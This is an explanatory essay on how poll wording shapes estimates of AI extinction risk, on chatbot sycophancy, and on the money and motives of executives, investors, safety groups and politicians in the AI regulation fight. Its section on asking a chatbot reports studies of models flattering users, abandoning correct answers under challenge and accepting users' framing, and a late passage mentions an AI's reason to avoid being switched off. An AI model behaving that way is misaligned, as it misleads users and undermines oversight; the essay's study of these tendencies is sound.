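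Results look very different when the question itself mentions AI. In a July 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters, 70 per cent agreed with the public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

These figures are compatible because each question measures something different. The open question measures what comes to mind, the list measures rank, and the statement measures support for a policy. The same person may never think of AI when asked how humanity could end, rank it below nuclear war on a list, and still agree that governments should work to prevent extinction from AI. The 70 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because people tend to agree with statements, and this one put AI next to two dangers that hardly anyone dismisses. A writer can make the fear look marginal or mainstream by choosing whether to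 quote the 4 per cent or the 70 per cent.

Polls that ask for the same estimate can get different answers. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the median was around 15 per cent, over seven times the 2 per cent from the survey of college graduates. The most common answer was about 1 per cent, so for the median to reach 15, the other answers must have been spread over much higher numbers. Some people who answered 50 may have meant only that they had no idea. The two surveys also polled different groups of people, so wording can't explain the whole difference.

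The result can depend as much on who answers as on the wording. About 40 per cent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement about a global priority in 2024, compared with 70 per cent of American voters the year before. At the Harvard event, 93 per cent of the audience agreed before Soares spoke.

Pollsters can guard against some of these problems, for example by reversing a statement for half the sample. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), a report on a series of American surveys, describes asking people whether they agreed with the sentence "I [support/oppose] government regulation that slows down AI development", with each person shown one of the two bracketed words. If most people agree with whichever version they see, their answers partly reflect a tendency to agree with any statement. But the report also says that its surveys didn't vary the framing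 systematically, because that would have made them too long.

### What the molehill phrase probably does

The evidence suggests that asking whether people are making a mountain out of a molehill would lower some estimates, mostly among those who have never thought about the subject. At Harvard, newcomers' answers changed most, and people without a figure in mind have little to go on except the question. Researchers and campaigners would probably change their answers very little. Much of the drop among the public would probably be a change in what people report rather than what they believe, as seems to have happened with the odds. All of this is inference, and the phrase could raise estimates if people found it condescending.

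A fairly cheap experiment could show whether the wording of a question changes what people believe about AGI risk or only what they report. Researchers could divide 3,000 people at random into three groups. They would ask the first whether AGI risk is making a mountain out of a molehill, the second whether the public worries too much, too little or about the right amount, and the third nothing. Everyone would then estimate the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. A week later, as Loftus and Palmer did, the researchers would ask again without the first question. If the molehill group gave lower estimates only on the first day, the phrase had changed what they reported. If their estimates were still lower a week later, it had probably changed what they believed. The researchers could also ask people to explain in their own words what they took "AGI risk" to mean, to check whether the groups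 had been answering different questions.

That experiment would still not measure how wording affects what institutions discuss. If editors and legislators ask only whether the fear is exaggerated, they may never discuss how large the danger is. The Hoes and Gilardi experiments on headlines have the same limit, since they measured only what individual readers think.

### Asking a chatbot

Many people now put questions about AGI risk to a chatbot, which may respond to the wording more than a person would because of sycophancy, the tendency of an AI model to agree with the view a user states or implies. Companies train models partly on people's ratings, and people often rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after users complained that it flattered them and endorsed bad ideas.

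Chatbots give similar answers to a neutrally worded question. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models the first AI Impacts question word for word, five times each. The median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten models gave answers between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. When researchers answered the same question in 2023, nine in ten gave answers between 0 and 70 per cent. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7 per cent for the cheapest to 13 per cent for the most expensive.

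This agreement is not independent evidence that the risk is 10 per cent, because the models learned from text that includes the published surveys. Their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters 18 per cent of the time. Kauk warns that chatbots may convey a consensus that doesn't exist among people. He also used a single prompt in English, so his study can't show how the models respond when a user asks, "The AI panic is overblown, isn't it?"

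Studies of sycophancy on other subjects suggest that a model's answer about AGI risk would lean towards the user's view. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading models on mathematical and medical questions and then challenged their answers. The models changed their answer to match the challenge in 58 per cent of cases. In about 44 per cent they moved from a wrong answer to a right one, and in about 15 per cent from a right answer to a wrong one. The models could have checked their answers to those questions, but they can't check an answer about AGI in the same way, so they have less basis for resisting a challenge.

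*Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared how eight models and people responded to requests for personal advice. The models accepted the user's framing of the problem in 90 per cent of their replies, while people did so in 60 per cent. If someone asks how to make a shy friend less selfish, for instance, a good adviser may question whether the friend is selfish. A chatbot that rarely questions such premises may answer "Why do people make such a mountain out of the AGI molehill?" with a list of reasons people exaggerate the risk, without mentioning that it is disputed whether they do.

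The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may be more or less swayed by hints. Neither study included questions about AI risk. *Ask Don't Tell*, a 2026 paper from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models were much more sycophantic when users made statements than when they asked questions, and that sycophancy increased as users sounded more certain. Having the model turn a user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic.

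A user who believes the fear is exaggerated should leave that opinion out and ask something like, "What is the probability that AI causes human extinction before 2100? Give a range, and the best reasons for a higher and a lower figure." Starting a new conversation helps, because earlier messages can reveal the user's opinion. Asking several times also helps, because in Kauk's study the average of five answers from a model was a good guide to its usual answer, while a single answer was fairly unreliable. Asking for the figure both as a percentage and as "1 in X" would show whether the answer scale affects chatbots as it did the college graduates.

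A user can also test a chatbot by asking it for a probability in two new conversations, after writing in one that the danger seems overblown and in the other that people seem to underestimate it. If repeated tests give 2 per cent in the first and 15 per cent in the second, the difference comes from the user's hint.

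## Who gains from calling the risk small or large

On 18 September 2026 an interviewer asked Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, why Americans should trust him about AI safety. Huang had said there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030 and that scaring people was irresponsible. Nvidia makes the chips that AI companies use to train and run their models. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*, demand for these chips has made Nvidia the world's most valuable company, worth $5.3 trillion.

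The question was fair, but it applies to nearly everyone in this debate. Some gain money if the public believes them, and others gain votes, donations or a reputation for having been right.

### Chip makers and investors

Huang answered that Nvidia's success depends on companies using AI safely. That is true of ordinary faults. Customers would buy less AI if it kept losing their records, and AI companies would then buy fewer chips. The argument is less reassuring about a disaster years away, because Nvidia gets its money when it sells the chips.

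Nvidia also disagrees with Anthropic about chip exports. It wants to sell more chips in China, while Anthropic has pressed for tighter export controls, so Nvidia benefits if officials think Anthropic's warnings are self-serving. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society* reports that in January Huang said no company should ask governments for more AI regulation. He called the intentions of those who do "deeply conflicted", because "obviously they're advocating for themselves". Hong's *They must be doing it for ulterior reasons* (2026) reports that by September Huang was saying AI leaders who frighten the public must have ulterior reasons. But Huang, also a chief executive, was advocating for himself when he said existing liability laws are enough.

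One of his remarks went against Nvidia's interest. In August he said that AI laboratories should pace themselves if they felt out of control, according to Dina's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026). Laboratories that slow down may need fewer chips. He risked very little by saying this, since it obliged nobody to do anything, but self-interest explains it less easily than it explains his figure of 0%.

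The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm owns shares in many AI companies, have spent far more on politics. They gave $116 million in the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026). Gifts of that size show that they care a great deal about the rules, but they might have given as much whether they thought the danger was imaginary or only expected regulation to cost them more than $116 million.

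### David Sacks

David Sacks, an investor, was President Trump's AI czar and now chairs his council of science advisers. In May 2025 he said that losing control of a superintelligence and losing jobs were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. He suspected Anthropic of having an agenda. That October he accused it of regulatory capture (getting regulators to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain). In August 2026 he compared a proposal to test models before release to queuing for a driving licence. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an admiring article, collects these statements.

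Sacks founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures. Hashim found in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (2026) that two senior Craft Ventures executives are among the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns to reduce AI regulation. Venture capitalists own stakes in young companies, which often find it harder than big companies do to afford the cost of complying with new rules.

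Still, Sacks doesn't dismiss every danger. Freedom Bunker quotes his fear that a company will train a superintelligence to regard itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. When Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, called in September for slower development, Sacks told them to "go ahead". He argued that the two companies lead the field and need nobody's permission, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). As an investor in start-ups, Sacks could gain if they took this advice, because a voluntary slowdown by the leaders would let smaller companies catch up.

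Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that Sacks also told CBS it made no sense for Amodei to run a leading AI company if he thought such AI would end humanity. Anthropic usually answers that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so careful developers should be in front. That may be right, but it also gives Anthropic a reason to grow as fast as it can, so outsiders need evidence beyond the company's word.

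### Anthropic, OpenAI and the makers of open models

Anthropic has the most to gain from a reputation for caution, and its critics and defenders both point to long lists of its conduct. Amodei gave his list in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode AI, which campaigns for AI regulation. It includes delaying the Mythos model, clashing with the Pentagon, supporting export controls, refusing to sell to Chinese companies and backing SB 53, a California law on AI safety. Calvin lists deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on AI that speeds up AI research, and a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system.

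In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi accepts that the acts on Amodei's list cost the company a good deal, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. He also doubts that the draft bill would have been better than no federal law. The two lists are compatible, because a company can give up some revenue for safety and still want weak rules where strict ones would hurt it most.

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company*, the signatories included two Nobel laureates, as well as people who want AI to speed up and people who want it to slow down. One of their objections was that in February Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause on its own if it lacked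 adequate safeguards.

OpenAI's leaders have supported both sides. Altman agreed with Amodei about slowing down, and the company paused some training and shelved a model in 2026, which presumably cost it money. But its president, Greg Brockman, helped fund the largest campaign against strict regulation.

Companies that make open models have a different stake. They publish the numbers that make up a model, so anyone can run or alter it and nobody can recall it. A law requiring developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would therefore hurt them most. Meta has released many open models, yet its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that people could lose control of a superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang hadn't said that Meta would slow down or that governments should step in.

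### The political money

A super PAC is an American political committee that can spend unlimited money on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Two networks built around super PACs fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. The results below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
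| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter oversight |
| Well-known donors | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, Amodei and other Anthropic staff |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Primary of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Bores lost. Leading the Future's higher success rate doesn't show that its money worked better, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Its strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News, in *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*, that the group backs candidates who understand the need for a national framework. One national law would be simpler for companies than 50 state laws, and it could also be weaker than the strictest of them.

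Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's policy arm on condition that none of it be used to help or oppose candidates. The gift could still help candidates indirectly, because if Anthropic pays for policy advertisements, other donors can spend their money on candidates. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to a linked super PAC, and Anthropic employees gave $2.15 million in one quarter.

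The Brockmans gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025, and the group said they would give another $25 million in 2026. They also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., which supports Trump. Brockman explained his political giving by saying that OpenAI's mission is "bigger than companies", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*.

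Brockman never made the second gift to Leading the Future. In June he told OpenAI's staff that he felt terrible about how much of a distraction the group had become and that he had no plans to give more, as Stan reports in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026). Ten days earlier, OpenAI had announced that no outside political group spoke for it. In July, some OpenAI employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC.

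This episode shows that employees can make a political position hard to maintain, but not that Brockman changed his mind about regulation or the danger. His stated reason was about the company's staff, and a company competing for scarce researchers has an interest in keeping them happy.

Both networks became more cautious as the election approached. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports an analysis by The Intercept which found that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending went to contested general elections. By then, opponents could attack a candidate for being backed by AI money.

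### Safety organisations, their funders and their critics

Some donors who fund warnings about AI also own part of the AI industry. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. In 2025, a fund associated with him recommended grants of $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. *Follow the Power*, by the newsletter amuseonx, gives these figures and notes that people from both groups promoted Jacob Coxon's resignation posts within minutes. It concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone.

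Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put his Anthropic shares into a foundation. Forbes estimated them at up to 0.8 per cent of the company, which would have been worth over $7 billion at May's valuation. The writer Kevin Bass claims that stories about AI doom raise the value of these shares, which then help to support METR, the group that tests Anthropic's models. Protos reported this claim in *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* without checking it. Moskovitz says he gets no personal benefit. METR refuses money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models for testing.

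These links are a good reason to want evaluators whose funders own no AI shares, but they are much weaker evidence of a plot to enrich the shareholders. Several of the groups want governments to restrict or stop the work on which Anthropic's value depends, and a ban on superintelligence could wipe out much of what Tallinn and Moskovitz invested. Dependence on worried donors is a more ordinary incentive and probably matters more, since it would make it awkward for a safety organisation's staff to conclude that the danger had passed.

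Critics of the industry have similar incentives. Many write books, give talks or run institutes that need grants, and someone who has said for years that language models are a dead end would lose face if proved wrong. Steven Pinker's admission that he had underestimated the models is notable because it went against this incentive. Ball accuses technology leaders of cultivating a myth that they are geniuses whose inventions nobody else can understand. He may be right, but he also has an incentive to attract readers.

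### Politicians

Sacks said in September that politicians had a reason to amplify fear of AI before an election. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The polls partly support Sacks's claim. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would do society more harm than good, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. But fear of AI did not guarantee victory. The pollster David Shor found that voters ranked AI only 22nd of 39 issues, even after Coxon's posts, according to Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*.

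Republicans who support fast development have donors behind them and can argue that China will win if America slows down, but they face the same voters. In a discussion with Shapira, the writer Robert Wright guessed that the federal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic was meant to let Republican candidates say they were dealing with AI. The only evidence he offered was the timing.

A few politicians have disappointed their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that its funders oppose. His position probably didn't go against his own interest, since so many voters want regulation.

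### Three theories about the companies' warnings

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, lists three cynical explanations for why a company would warn that its own product could kill everyone, and rejects all of them.

On the first theory, the warnings are advertising. If an AI is clever enough to wipe out humanity, it must be clever enough to handle a company's accounts. Anthropic's conduct lends this some support. In the document it filed before selling shares, it described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next, and the Center for AI Safety's signatories object to much the same process as a danger. But most customers want a product that does as it is told. Sacks himself says that the market punishes unpredictable models and that their makers face huge legal claims if a model enables a serious attack. Those are strong reasons for a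 company to keep quiet about danger. Zvi adds that AI companies discourage their employees from discussing it, which would be a strange way to run an advertising campaign. (Managers might also simply want to control what the public hears.)

According to the second theory, companies talk about extinction to keep newspapers from writing about plagiarism or the water that data centres use. Such talk could have that effect without anyone intending it. Showing intent would take something like an internal memo, and Alexander's critics haven't produced one. If companies did plan this, the plan has gone badly, since 43 cities voted in 2026 to restrict data centres.

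Regulatory capture is the most popular and most plausible theory. Suppose a law makes every AI developer spend $5 million on safety tests. That is 10% of sales for a company with sales of $50 million, but only 0.01% for one with sales of $50 billion, so the law might protect the large company from the small one. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, argues that Anthropic has a particular motive because it sells closed models, and businesses can use open models instead.

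Whether regulation favors big AI companies depends on the details of the rules. Anthropic supported SB 53, which does little to shut out start-ups because it puts its heaviest duties on the largest developers. The theory also doesn't easily explain why other large investors, Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman, paid for a campaign against strict rules. If such rules reliably enriched big AI companies, they should have wanted them too. A defender of the theory can reply that rules written by Anthropic would help Anthropic rather than its rivals.

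### What Alexander's reply leaves open

Alexander first argues that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. He cites the latest AI Impacts survey, which mostly reached academics, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun and now campaigns about the danger. LeCun is the only one of the three who runs an AI company and the only one who isn't worried.

This shows that the companies didn't invent the fear. But the survey probably reached too few company employees to fully establish that they are as worried as academics.

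Alexander also shows that company leaders were worried about the risks before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't yet work in technology, he took part in a long discussion of the risks with Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an employee of OpenAI, he told a podcast that AI developers would have to cooperate to avoid an arms race. That year he hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories working with an international body like NATO. Amodei had no Anthropic shares to promote then, and what he wanted closely resembles his 2026 call for companies to slow down together.

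Amodei could hardly have been planning a share sale in 2013, so this is strong evidence that his fear is sincere. But he could be sincere and still prefer rules that suit his company. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how American Baptists and bootleggers both supported laws that closed bars on Sundays. The Baptists objected to drinking, and the bootleggers wanted less competition. Alexander makes a good case that Amodei is sincere like the Baptists, but Amodei could also have the bootleggers' motive. The draft bill that would have overridden state laws raises that suspicion, and we can't resolve it by looking at what he believed in 2013.

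Alexander has ties too, since he co-wrote *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Project, which gets money from the fund associated with Tallinn. Readers can still check the dates of Amodei's statements.

### Selling doubt

People who minimise the risk face a parallel accusation, that they behave like tobacco and oil companies. In 1954 American tobacco companies promised in newspaper advertisements to support research into smoking and health, then spent decades insisting that the link with cancer was unproven. An executive at one of them wrote in 1969 that "doubt is our product". Exxon's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company told the public for years that the science was too uncertain to act on. Neither industry had to win the scientific argument, because governments were slow to act as long as the public thought that experts disagreed.

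Some of this fits AI. Nvidia and the investors behind Leading the Future profit from fast development, oppose strict rules, and have the money to be heard. They can also benefit from delays to those rules even if the public never accepts that the risk is zero.

The comparison fails because the evidence differs. Doctors could count deaths among smokers and non-smokers, and climate scientists could measure temperatures. Most of the relevant scientists already agreed by the time the companies were spreading doubt, so the companies were creating a false impression of disagreement. Nobody can collect comparable data on deaths from superintelligence, and sceptics are right that experts disagree about it.

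The tobacco companies were also dishonest, since they publicly denied risks that they acknowledged in internal papers. No comparable document has shown that Huang or Andreessen privately fears extinction. Such a document would make the comparison much stronger, though it would still be evidence more about their honesty than about AI. The tobacco industry also never had a leading company whose chief executive campaigned for tighter rules on the grounds that its product might kill everyone.

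### How to weigh interested testimony

A listener can account for a speaker's interest by asking how likely he would be to say the same thing if it were false. If he would be equally likely to say it either way, his saying it is no evidence. Suppose Huang would call the risk negligible 95 per cent of the time if it were negligible, and 90 per cent of the time if it were serious, because Nvidia's business requires it. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that the risk was serious should lower that estimate only to about 9.5 per cent after hearing him.

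A statement is stronger evidence when the speaker would seldom make it unless it were true. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real puts the odds at 1 to 9. If they then hear a statement that is six times likelier when the danger is real than when it isn't, the odds become 6 to 9, which is six chances in 15, or 40 per cent. These numbers are invented, and few people could honestly put a figure as exact as six on anyone's testimony, but the calculation shows how much one good witness should change an open-minded listener's belief.

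A warning is often more informative when the speaker gives something up to make it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he risked losing $2 million in shares. Alexander cites him and Coxon to show that warnings aren't a way of getting rich. But a sacrifice is mainly evidence that the speaker is sincere, not that the speaker is right, since people have given up fortunes for religions that contradict each other.

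A single resignation is weaker evidence than it feels, because in a company with 2,000 researchers, one or two will probably resign in alarm even if the danger is slight. It would be more useful to know what share of the 2,000 agree. Listeners also shouldn't count every warning as separate evidence, because one speaker may be repeating another. Suppose a listener puts the chance that the danger is real at 10 per cent, then hears a warning that is six times as likely to be given if the danger is real as if it is not. That warning should raise the listener's estimate to 40 per cent. A second, independent warning of the same strength should raise it to 80 per cent, but if the second speaker is only repeating the first, it should stay at 40 per cent.

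These rules apply to claims that the audience must take on trust, such as what a company has seen in a model it hasn't released, but not to arguments whose steps anyone can check. Huang says that existing liability laws cover the damage AI does, and a lawyer can test that by reading the laws, whatever Huang stands to gain. Likewise, the argument that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off doesn't become weaker if a company profits from it. A speaker's interest is a reason to check his argument carefully and to look for facts he may have left out, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

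People on both sides of most disputes about AI stand to gain from their positions, but that doesn't make either position wrong. Amodei wants governments to be able to block a dangerous model before its release, and Sacks thinks that would be a terrible idea. Both have money at stake, but Congress will still either grant or withhold that power, and one choice will be better than the other.
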